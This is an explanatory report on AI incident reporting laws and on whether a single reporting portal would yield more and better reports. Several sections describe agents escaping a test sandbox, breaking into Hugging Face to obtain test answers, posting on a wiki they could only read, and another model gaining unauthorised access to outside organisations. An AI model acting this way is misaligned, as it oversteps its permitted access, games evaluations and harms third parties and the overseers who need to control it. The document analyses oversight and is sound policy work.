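# Unified AI incident reporting channels: does one portal produce more and better reports?

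## What is an AI incident report, and what can it mean to unify reporting?

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. Some definitions also include near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. An incident report is an account of such an event sent to a body that can investigate it, act on it or learn from it. The sender is often the firm that built or used the system. Reporting may be voluntary or required by a reporting duty, a legal obligation to tell a named authority about a defined kind of event by a deadline.

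One event can trigger several of these duties. If an AI system leaks hospital records, the leak may have to be reported to a data protection authority, a cybersecurity agency and a regulator of AI products, each with its own form, deadline and definition of a reportable incident. A common proposal is to let firms report to all of them through one portal, in the hope that firms will file more and better reports if reporting takes less effort. AI incident reporting is too new to show whether they would, but drug safety, patient safety, data breach notification and one-stop government services have much longer records.

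### Three definitions and one event

In 2024 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, published a definition of an AI incident that other bodies have since borrowed. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) lists four kinds of harm that make an event an incident: injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. These categories are broad enough to include psychological harm, which counts as harm to health, and a company's financial or reputational loss, which counts as harm to property. The harm must have happened, however. An event that could plausibly lead to harm, including a near miss, is classed as an "AI hazard".

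The AI Incident Database, a public archive of documented AI harms, uses a different definition. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system played a part. The harm need only be "alleged" because the archive works from public sources and does not rule on who is right. In a "near harm" event, the system must have helped start a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm, and something outside the system must have broken the chain. A robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power meets this definition, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not, because its safeguard worked.

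The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, defines only serious incidents and requires reports only of those. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Even a large blackout therefore falls outside the infrastructure category if engineers reverse it within hours. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets the fundamental-rights category as covering only significant interference on a large scale. The Act's definition does not include near misses.

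A break-in in July 2026, described in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), illustrates the difference. OpenAI was testing how well agents built on two of its models, one of them unreleased, could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off the filters that normally block such activity and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. The agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet. Then, apparently without any human telling them to, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test.

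This was an incident under the OECD's definition. The monetary harm was limited, but the definition sets no minimum. It also fits the AI Incident Database's definition, because the break-in would not have happened without the agents. It may not have been reportable under American state law, however. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", which all three laws define using the same four categories. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert its controls, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena find room for doubt about every element of this category, especially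 the increased risk, and conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the same break-in was reportable in Europe, but warns that future ones may not be. OpenAI disclosed it to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises providers of the largest general-purpose models. The EU's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over such events has raised the question of whether the EU AI Act covers models that escape a test environment, according to *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026).

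Suppose Hugging Face's engineers had spotted the agents and locked them out before they reached anything. This would still be an incident under the AI Incident Database's definition, because an outsider stopped the harm. The OECD would call it a hazard. Under the AI Act it would not be a serious incident, since none of the listed harms followed. If OpenAI's sandbox had held, the event would usually fall outside the AI Incident Database's definition too. The American state laws give an odd result because their deception category does not depend on harm. Whether or not the real break-in is reportable under that category, the near miss would be treated in about the same way.

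The NIS2 Directive, which sets cybersecurity rules for operators of essential and important services in the EU, covers incidents that are merely capable of causing severe operational disruption. An operator may therefore have to report a near miss to a cybersecurity agency even though nobody has to report it to an AI regulator. Other hazardous industries routinely monitor near misses, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. Before a better portal could provide one, someone would have to decide that it should cover near misses.

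### Duties and channels

A reporting duty specifies who must report what, to whom and by when. A reporting channel is the means of submitting the report, such as a form, a portal, a telephone line or a data connection. Duties and channels don't have to match one to one. A firm might fulfill one duty through two channels, by telephoning a first warning and uploading the full account a week later. It might also fulfill three duties with a single upload.

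A single portal changes where firms send reports, but it can leave every reporting duty unchanged. A firm must still work out, law by law, whether an event crosses the threshold, meaning the level of harm or risk above which it must report, and which deadlines apply. In one example from the Commission's draft guidance, a water network uses an AI system to decide which pipes to replace first. The system relies on a variable that correlates with the ethnicity of neighbourhoods, so some groups wait longer for safe water. If one of the neglected pipes then bursts, the utility may have to report the disruption under the EU's rules for critical infrastructure. The provider, the firm that developed the AI system, must report under the AI Act, but on the Commission's reading only about the discrimination. One portal could receive both reports, but the utility and the provider would still have to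 file them separately.

Legislators can also reduce double reporting without changing the reporting channels. Article 73 of the EU AI Act, which sets out the duty to report serious incidents, already does this in part. If other EU legislation imposes equivalent reporting obligations on the provider of certain high-risk systems, the AI Act requires that provider to report only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations. A similar limit applies to medical devices.

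Providers of AI in machinery, lifts or toys may still have to report the same incident under both the AI Act and product law, and the draft guidance leaves the details for later. It also warns of overlaps with the duty to notify personal data breaches and with the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. Manufacturers have had to report under that act since 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. There is probably little practical experience of these overlaps, because the EU has postponed its obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027, as National Law Review notes.

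A reporting system involves many design choices besides the channel. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) derives seven dimensions of institutional design from a literature review, none of which is the form or portal: the policy goal, who submits and receives reports, the type of incident, how far the risk has materialised, enforcement, anonymity, and what happens after a report arrives.

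### Five degrees of unification

People who call for "unified reporting" may have any of the following in mind.

1. An information point is a website that tells people where and how to report but takes no reports itself. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) comes close: providers can download a draft form there, but the report itself will go to a national authority.
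2. A common template is one set of questions that several authorities use, while each keeps its own channel. EU financial regulation provides standard templates and a glossary of this kind for reporting major IT incidents to the competent authorities.
3. A single entry point is one portal that takes a report once and passes it to every authority with a right to it. A manufacturer would file once about a talking toy that recorded children and gave them dangerous advice, and the portal would send the report to both the data protection authority and the product safety authority.
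4. A single recipient authority is one public body that receives the reports and acts on them. California's SB 53 comes near this by naming the state's Office of Emergency Services, though reports of imminent danger to life go to whichever authority is appropriate.
5. A single duty is one legal obligation with one definition and one deadline. A federal statute that replaced the Californian, New York and Illinois duties would create one for the United States.

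Achieving one of these does not guarantee the others. The three American states already share a definition, word for word, but a developer still has to comply with three laws. A government could send every report to one authority and still keep half a dozen forms.

The degrees also save different kinds of work. An information point saves searching, and a common template or a single entry point saves typing. Only a single duty saves a firm's lawyers from having to work out whether the event counts under each separate law, which may well take longer than filling in the form for an event like the Hugging Face break-in. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a database can easily hold several classifications of the same event, because they serve different purposes, but that conflicting legal definitions cause friction because they determine people's obligations. A single entry point doesn't remove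 that friction, because the conflicting definitions still apply.

Near misses show a drawback of a single reporting duty. Cybersecurity agencies want reports of events that could have caused severe disruption, while the AI Act's definition covers only events that have led to harm. One definition for both would either send AI regulators reports they have not asked for or cut off warnings that cybersecurity agencies now receive. A portal that routes reports under separate definitions avoids both problems, which may be a good reason to prefer it even though it saves reporters less work.

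### Volume and quality

Whether unified reporting works depends on what one measures. Volume can mean the number of reports filed, or it can mean coverage, the share of reportable events that receive at least one report. Underreporting is the share that receives none. An authority can easily count its reports, but to know its coverage it would also need to know how many reportable events nobody reported.

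The AI Incident Database's editors treat a report as evidence and an incident as the event behind it. A second newspaper article or a later lawsuit about the same event therefore adds a report to the existing record and doesn't create a new incident. A regulator that counts forms could count the same incident more than once.

The number of reports can fall while the coverage of events rises. With a single entry point, a firm that used to report the same event to three authorities files once instead of three times, so the total falls even though each authority knows as much as before. If easier filing also leads the firm to report a few events that would otherwise have gone unreported, coverage rises while the total still falls.

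The number of reports can also rise while coverage stays the same or falls. Firms that fear punishment for silence may turn to defensive reporting, filing reports of little value to protect themselves, without bringing any more reportable events to light. If this paperwork takes up the time of the people who should be looking for serious events, coverage may drop. Coverage can also drop when legislators extend a reporting duty to near misses. More reports come in, but the number of reportable events may grow faster.

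The number of reports also depends on the counting rules. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm that one model causes across many people or many separate deployments. If a new portal uses different rules, the figures before and after its launch are not comparable. A rise or fall in reports after channels merge therefore doesn't prove that the merger succeeded or failed.

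Report quality has four parts: completeness (how much of the information needed to assess an event the report contains), accuracy (whether that information is true), timeliness (whether it arrives soon enough to matter) and usefulness (whether the authority can act on it). These can conflict. Article 73 lets a provider send an incomplete first report and finish it later, which gives up some completeness for speed. It also requires a report once a causal link between the AI system and the harm is reasonably likely, even if unproven, so some early reports will identify the wrong cause.

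A firm can also complete every required field and still tell the authority very little. Arnold and Llerena note that existing incident reporting laws require little more than the date and a brief summary. A report on the Hugging Face break-in could have met that standard without explaining how hard the sandbox was to escape or how long OpenAI took to notice. They add that when information stays in a state agency with limited authority, reporting carries most of its burden and brings little of its benefit, so a report's usefulness depends on the recipient as much as on the author.

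It also depends on what other reports the authorities receive. In its draft guidance, the Commission argues that without the limit to serious incidents, authorities could receive a flow of reports that call for no action or attention. A single entry point adds another difficulty, because the same form has to serve authorities that need different facts. After the hospital leak, the data protection authority will want to know whose records got out, and the AI regulator will want to know why the system released them.

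## Who must report AI incidents today, and what has been reported?

At the end of 2026, few firms have a legal duty to report AI incidents as such. The rules in force bind developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The EU has a much broader duty for high-risk systems, such as recruitment software and hospital triage tools, but it probably won't apply until December 2027. Public sources show only one undisputed report, from OpenAI to the AI Office, and a second that journalists disagree about. Anyone measuring a new portal's effect on AI incident reporting will therefore have almost no earlier figures for comparison.

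### Developers of the most capable models

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. They must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. The Act sets no number of days, but providers can show that they comply by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets specific deadlines. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, signatories have five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Code allows ten days to report a death and two to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

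The Code also covers near misses, which the Act leaves out. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, finds them in three of the Code's measures. A near miss can oblige a company to reassess its safety framework or update its report on a model, and it also informs the company's search for new risks. The largest developers may therefore already keep internal records of near misses, though they have to report only serious incidents.

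The law firm Steptoe notes that the AI Omnibus, a regulation of July 2026, postponed many of the Act's rules but did not change the duties on general-purpose models. The AI Office has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. According to another law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can require a provider to reduce a risk, ask it in serious cases to withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Incomplete information can also lead to a fine, so companies have a reason both to report and to report thoroughly.

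Since January 2026, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has required "frontier developers" to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. The term covers firms that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents but don't face these penalties.

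Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page describes the office's online portal, where both developers and members of the public can file reports. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. The office or the state's Attorney General may pass reports on to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, so one report could reach several recipients if officials decide to share it.

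SB 53 also offers a way to avoid double reporting without a portal. The office may designate a federal law whose reporting rules are equivalent or stricter, and a developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rules instead. This would save developers a filing, but the federal law doesn't have to require a report to California, so the state might never get a copy.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred. It also creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Once the law takes effect, a developer could have 72 hours to report an event to New York and 15 days to report it to California.

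### High-risk systems in the EU

Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers far more firms, since it applies to providers of any high-risk system on the EU market. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring, exam marking, CV sorting and robot-assisted surgery as examples. Providers must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, in each country where the incident occurred. If one incident harmed people in three countries, the provider would have to notify authorities in all three.

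The authorities must then notify the Commission immediately of any serious incident and, if a report concerns fundamental rights, inform the national bodies that protect those rights. The Act thus already requires authorities to do some of the routing that a single entry point would do, but it leaves the initial filings to the provider.

The usual deadline is 15 days. It is ten days for a death, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which harms people's collective interests in several EU countries. The Act also requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to inform providers immediately. This matters because the clock can start when the deployer becomes aware of the incident, even if the provider doesn't know about it yet. If a hospital took a week to pass on news of a death, the provider could have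 only three days left to report it.

Providers must also investigate the incident and take corrective action. Until they have told the authorities, they may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 lists software updates, modified log files and overwritten training data as examples of such alterations. A routine update could therefore destroy evidence, so a prompt first report is valuable even if it contains little. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report.

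Article 73's reporting duty is formally in force, but probably nobody has to file a report under it today. The duty binds only "providers of high-risk AI systems", and the Omnibus postponed the sections of the Act that classify systems as high-risk and set requirements for them. Article 73 is in a different chapter and keeps its original date, 2 August 2026, according to the amended timetable reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

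Besides the delay to December 2027 for stand-alone systems, the Omnibus gave systems built into regulated products until August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus itself, attributes the delay to late technical standards and countries' slowness in setting up national authorities. It also envisages the Commission limiting some of the Act's obligations for products whose own safety laws give equivalent protection. Some overlaps between reporting duties may therefore shrink before the duties start.

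The guidance is also still a draft. The European Commission took comments until 7 November 2025, and the law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026. The Commission does not appear to have published one. The draft's interpretations of the law, including its narrow reading of the fundamental-rights category, may change before any provider has to rely on them.

### Other countries

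Official channels elsewhere mostly take in something other than AI incidents.

- China's 2023 measures on generative AI require providers that discover illegal content to stop it and report it to the authorities, so the duty concerns what a model produces more than the harm that follows.
- India's cybersecurity agency requires reports within six hours of many kinds of cyber incident, including attacks on AI systems. Harm caused by an AI system that nobody attacked falls outside this rule.
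- South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, comes closer. Operators of very large models must have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and must submit the results of their safety measures to the science ministry.
- The United Kingdom has no general AI incident duty. An AI tool that is a medical device comes under the medicines regulator's rules, as any other device would.

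### A death and a data leak in one hospital

A hypothetical example shows how the European duties apply together. An AI triage tool in an EU hospital ranks a patient as low priority, and the patient dies before a doctor intervenes. In the same week, records that the tool handled leak online. The example assumes that the postponed AI Act rules have taken effect and that the tool is a medical device, as software that guides treatment decisions usually is.

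The Medical Device Regulation covers the death, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the leak. NIS2 also covers the leak if it is a significant cybersecurity incident for the hospital. The AI Act would ordinarily cover the death too, but for medical devices its Article 73 limits the reporting duty to breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights. The Commission's draft guidance on the Act includes a similar case as an example of indirect harm, in which an AI system wrongly classes a patient as low risk and a doctor then misses the illness.

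| Filing | Who owes it | Recipient | Deadline after becoming aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, under the Medical Device Regulation | The manufacturer of the tool | The national medical device authority | 10 days |
| Death, under the AI Act | Nobody, because the tool is a medical device | None | None |
| Breach of fundamental-rights obligations, under the AI Act | The manufacturer, as provider, if the tool caused such a breach on a large scale | The authority that the country has chosen for this purpose | 15 days |
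| Leak, under the GDPR | The hospital | The data protection authority | 72 hours |
| Leak, under NIS2 | The hospital, if the incident is significant | The national cybersecurity authority or response team | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notification in 72 hours, final report a month after that |

If the tool made a single bad error, the manufacturer files one report and the hospital files four, and these go to three authorities in total. The hospital must also tell patients whose records leaked if the leak puts them at high risk, which is likely with medical records.

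Whether the AI Act requires a report depends on facts that the hospital may not know in the first week. If the manufacturer finds that the tool has been ranking patients from one ethnic group too low for months, it must report the discrimination. It arguably must also report the leak under the AI Act if the tool itself exposed thousands of records in breach of data protection law, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. The manufacturer would not have this duty if a thief had copied the records from an ordinary server.

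Under the rule against double reporting, the manufacturer doesn't have to report the death twice, but the death never enters the AI Act's reporting system. This may do little harm, because the medical device authority will usually also enforce the AI Act for medical devices and will hear about the death anyway. It is less clear whether the Commission, which is best placed to notice that the same tool has failed in four countries, would hear about it.

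A single entry point would help the hospital most. It could combine the 72-hour notifications about the leak, which go to two authorities and describe largely the same facts. The manufacturer would still file its own report. If the tool were not a medical device, the provider would have to report the death under the AI Act within ten days, but no device report would be required, so the number of reports would be the same.

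Today, the example would involve no AI Act filings. The manufacturer and the hospital would still report under the other three laws, but AI involvement does not trigger any of those reporting requirements.

### What OpenAI has reported

The best-documented report to an AI authority concerns the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. When it disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it said it had told law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its models had done it. Bastians and Herbosch confirm that OpenAI also informed the AI Office. Hugging Face had therefore reported to the police before the public knew that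 OpenAI was involved, and a channel open only to AI developers could not have taken that first report.

In the other event, in May 2026, OpenAI agents posted thousands of messages on a German-language wiki that they only had permission to read. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September, after outside researchers had made it public. Two days later Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI.

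Journalists disagree about what that report covered. The Next Web, citing Reuters, says it concerned the wiki. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, says OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in but not the wiki event. Regnier's statement, as other outlets relay it, fits either account. According to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), he said a report had arrived but did not specify the event. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026), a story from the Spanish news agency EFE, says only that the Commission confirmed the report after the wiki event came to light. He may have meant the Hugging Face report, in which case some reporters misunderstood him. A date would have helped settle the question, but Regnier declined to say when OpenAI had sent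 the report.

A third event had produced no formal report by mid-September. Independent researchers said that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the event and was in touch with OpenAI, but that the company had filed nothing. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' more serious allegations.

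Anthropic also had an incident over the summer, when one of its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, says that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about their incidents. Although both are among the best-resourced AI companies in the world, the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

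### Did the law require these reports?

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about how far the AI Act applies to such events. For the Hugging Face break-in, the disagreement is mainly about which model was responsible. Article 55 applies once a provider has placed a model on the market, and OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model it had never released. DIGITAL SME, an association of smaller European technology firms, replies that another model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available in Europe, so its provider had to report the incident.

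DIGITAL SME seems to have the better argument about this case. Nothing in the duty as described suggests that it stops applying to a released model because an unreleased one did more of the damage. But the argument wouldn't apply to a break-in that involved only unreleased models, and companies usually test their most capable models before releasing them. The Act also exempts AI built and used solely for scientific research and development, and people disagree about whether a company can use that exemption for its own internal tests.

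The wiki event raises a different problem, because its harm is hard to identify. Hennis goes through the Act's categories and finds that nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, no published account shows a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, and messages on a dormant website fall far short of serious property damage. The Code of Practice doesn't fill the gap. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that none of the Code's deadlines cover this kind of event.

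Hennis assumes that OpenAI did report the wiki event and suggests two reasons a company might file when it doesn't have to. The Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which makes filing less risky, and OpenAI had just said publicly that it needed to disclose more. Euractiv says OpenAI reported only the most serious of its known incidents, and draws almost the opposite conclusion, that the company may be interpreting its duty to report narrowly. Until someone establishes what the September report was about, the wiki event isn't good evidence of either over-reporting or underreporting.

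If OpenAI was required to report the wiki event, it may have done so late. The event took place in May, and according to The Next Web, Reuters established that OpenAI's leadership knew about it weeks before the company said anything publicly. That would be hard to reconcile with a duty to report "without undue delay".

A single portal would have changed little in any of these cases. OpenAI needed to report to only one EU authority, the AI Office, and the Commission had published a reporting template in November 2025. If the company had any difficulty, it was in deciding whether each event counted as a reportable incident. In September it announced an internal framework for reporting misalignment, its term for models that act in ways nobody intended, and disclosed further cases. The framework may increase the number of reports more than a new form would, because it covers events that cause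 no obvious damage.

### How many reports are there?

Neither California nor the AI Office appears to have published a count of incident reports. California's first figures should come in 2027, because SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to produce an anonymised annual summary from 1 January. The summary must cover the incidents that the office has reviewed, but the office can set the public's reports aside, so the total may be lower than the number of reports it received. A very low figure would not prove that developers are hiding incidents. The Hugging Face break-in arguably fell below the state's threshold, so a year with no reportable incidents is quite possible.

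The longer records come from archives that rely largely on the press. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56 per cent more than for 2023. It is unclear how much of that increase reflects more harm rather than more journalists writing about AI.

The OECD also runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards, which gathers news coverage automatically. It has at least two entries for what appears to be the Hugging Face break-in. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), dated 21 July, says that nobody stole customer data. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), dated a week later, adds four affected platforms and says that data did leave the systems. The differences may reflect what reporters had learned in the meantime, but an AI model wrote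 both summaries. Anyone who counts entries will also count the break-in twice.

Press-based archives also miss the events that a reporting duty is meant to uncover. A break-in at a well-known AI company gets into the news within days. If a triage tool ranked a patient too low, the case would probably appear in neither archive unless the family sued or a journalist took an interest.

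## Which reasons for not reporting can a single portal remove?

An AI incident reaches an authority only if somebody notices it, recognises that it is reportable, knows where to report it and decides to file. A single portal makes it easier to find where to report and reduces the work of filing. It does little about incidents that nobody notices or that firms don't recognise as reportable. It may also discourage firms from filing if they expect more authorities to read each report.

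### A model of lost reports

The steps can be written as a multiplication, in which each share covers only the events that got through the step before:

events reported = events × share noticed × share recognised as reportable × share where the reporter knows the channel × share then filed

The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured these shares for AI.

| | Separate channels | One portal | One portal, but wider sharing deters firms |
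|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable events | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share noticed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share recognised as reportable | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Share where the reporter knows the channel | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Share then filed | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Events reported | 60 | 108 | 54 |

In this example, a portal that firms trust raises the number of reported events by 80 per cent, and one that they fear lowers it slightly. The break-even filing rate is one third, because a third of the 180 events that reach the last step is 60, the number reported before.

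That break-even point depends on how many reporters didn't already know the channel. Firms like OpenAI know how to reach the AI Office, so any drop in their willingness to file is a net loss. A small company that uses recruitment software may never have heard of its market surveillance authority, and a well-publicised portal could help it a great deal.

Even a portal that everyone knew and used would bring in only 200 of the 1,000 events, because the other 800 drop out before the reporting stage. Better monitoring that increased the share of events noticed from 0.5 to 0.9 would raise the number reported from 60 to 108, the same gain as from the trusted portal, without any change to the channels.

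Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services, which found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of them. They add that firms may be unable to detect harms with diffuse effects, in which case they depend on the people affected to report them. A portal that also took reports from the public would catch some of these cases.

A portal could include a short questionnaire that helps firms recognise reportable events and lists the duties that apply. This works only where the law is clear. A questionnaire could not have settled, for example, whether OpenAI's wiki messages were a serious incident.

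Changing a duty to report can have a large effect on the number of reports even when the channel stays the same. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US non-profit, runs the CyberTipline, the single national channel where technology companies must report suspected child sexual exploitation. In 2024 Congress extended the duty to online enticement and child sex trafficking. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, trafficking reports rose by 323 per cent in 2025 and enticement reports by 158 per cent, and the new law contributed to both increases. More than 2,000 companies had registered to use the channel, but just over 300 filed a report that year. Many of the others may have had nothing to report, but knowing about the channel doesn't guarantee that a company will report.

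### The counting trap

Suppose each reported event produced an average of 2.5 filings under separate channels. The 60 reported events would then have produced 150 filings, while the portal's 108 events would produce one each. The number of filings would fall by 28 per cent even though the number of reported events rose by 80 per cent.

If firms distrust the portal, the count falls to 54, so the total declines in both cases. To tell the two cases apart, authorities would have to match their duplicate reports before the merger and count the separate events they describe.

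Something similar happened at the CyberTipline, where reports fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024. NCMEC (2025) attributes part of the fall to a new feature that lets large platforms bundle related reports, for example about one viral image, without losing information on the users involved. It also cites less reporting by some companies and the spread of end-to-end encryption, which can prevent platforms from seeing what their users send. The totals alone don't show how much each cause contributed.

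A count of reports also doesn't show how many are usable. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) therefore separates illegal, detected, reported and "uniquely actionable" incidents in its model of CyberTipline reporting. Reported incidents can far outnumber uniquely actionable ones. Of the 1.5 million reports in 2025 that involved generative AI, more than 1.1 million came from Amazon AI Services, which had found suspected abuse images in training data. None of these Amazon reports contained actionable information about an offender or a victim.

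A single channel and a legal duty had not prevented this. NCMEC tells companies when their reports consistently lack substance, and this feedback may have contributed to the significant improvements it saw from Amazon in early 2026.

### What reporting costs the reporter

Research on public benefits offers a useful way to sort the burdens that stop people from using a channel. *Administrative Burden* (Moynihan, Herd and Harvey, 2014) distinguishes learning, compliance and psychological costs. Learning costs are the effort of finding out that a programme exists and whether one qualifies. Compliance costs are the work of filling in forms, supplying documents and following rules. Psychological costs include stigma, stress and a loss of autonomy, and *Administrative Burdens in the Social Safety Net* (Herd and Moynihan, 2025) describes them as emotional responses to dealing with the state.

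A portal should help most with the burden of learning how to report. In surveys about the Earned Income Tax Credit, a US benefit for low-paid workers, 43 per cent of eligible people did not know the programme existed and 33 per cent wrongly thought they did not qualify. A portal is a good remedy when a firm doesn't know where to report. A firm that doesn't realise its incident is reportable is more like the people who misjudged their eligibility, and it needs an explanation of the rules.

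Reminders from the tax authority increased take-up by 41 per cent among people who had not claimed, and simple reminders worked better than complicated ones. An AI regulator would struggle to copy this because it usually doesn't know which firms have had an incident, whereas the tax authority has records showing who is probably eligible.

Each duplicate form that a portal removes lowers compliance costs. Moynihan and colleagues draw on behavioural economics to argue that even small burdens can have large effects, because people give too much weight to present effort and tend to stick with the status quo. This argument probably applies more to an overworked hospital manager than to a leading AI developer with a legal department.

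Psychological barriers are harder to remove with a better form. In one survey of people who were probably eligible for food stamps but didn't receive them, 27 per cent said they would not apply. Many disliked the idea of depending on the government or of others knowing they needed help. An engineer reporting a mistake may feel a similar reluctance, and sending the report to five authorities could make it worse.

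The framework applies imperfectly to AI incident reporting because benefit claimants stand to receive money, whereas a firm that reports its own failure may be investigated. The same cut in paperwork will therefore probably raise incident reporting by less than it raises benefit claims.

### When silence is cheaper

Filing a report takes staff time, may give evidence to people who want to sue the firm, and may damage its reputation if the report becomes public. A firm that cares only about money will file if the expected penalty for not filing, plus the value of any help it would receive for filing, outweighs these costs.

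Laube and Böhme (2015), in *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities*, turn part of this comparison into a formal model. A regulator oversees two firms, and a security breach at one can spread to the other. A firm that reports a breach pays a disclosure cost, D, which covers both paperwork and the damage from publicity. A silent firm avoids this cost unless the regulator audits it. The audit then reveals the breach, and the firm pays D plus a sanction, S. If the probability of an audit is a, silence costs a × (D + S) on average, so the firm reports only if

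a ≥ D / (D + S)

If the sanction equals the disclosure cost, the regulator must audit half of all firms. In 2012 Germany had about 80,000 firms with more than 50 employees, so a law covering all of them would have required more than 40,000 audits. Higher sanctions would reduce that number, but they would also hurt firms that never noticed the breach, because auditors can't tell whether a firm hid a breach or missed it. Laube and Böhme assume in their worked examples that firms miss 20 per cent of breaches, and they call that rate optimistic.

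A portal lowers only the paperwork part of D. As an illustration, suppose reporting a serious incident costs a firm 10 in paperwork and 90 in publicity, and the sanction is 100. Halving the paperwork reduces the required audit probability from 50 per cent to 49. For a minor incident with the same paperwork and sanction but a publicity cost of 2, it falls from 11 per cent to 7. If wider sharing also raises the publicity cost of the serious incident to 120, the required probability for that incident rises to 56 per cent, even with the paperwork halved. A portal could therefore bring in more reports of minor incidents and fewer of serious ones.

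In much of the world, the law also imposes little or no penalty for failing to report AI incidents. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found only three provisions that state both a reporting deadline and a consequence for missing it, and two originate in the EU. The model predicts that, without a consequence, firms will stay silent whenever reporting would hurt them at all, however good the portal is.

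The model's main weakness for AI is that it assumes an audit always finds an unreported breach. An auditor can look for signs of an intruder in server logs, but finding out that a triage tool ranks some patients too low may take months of data on their outcomes. Outsiders sometimes find the incident instead, as they did with OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face and on the German wiki. A developer therefore has reason to expect discovery when its system damages someone else's system, but much less when the harm stays inside a hospital or the developer's own laboratory.

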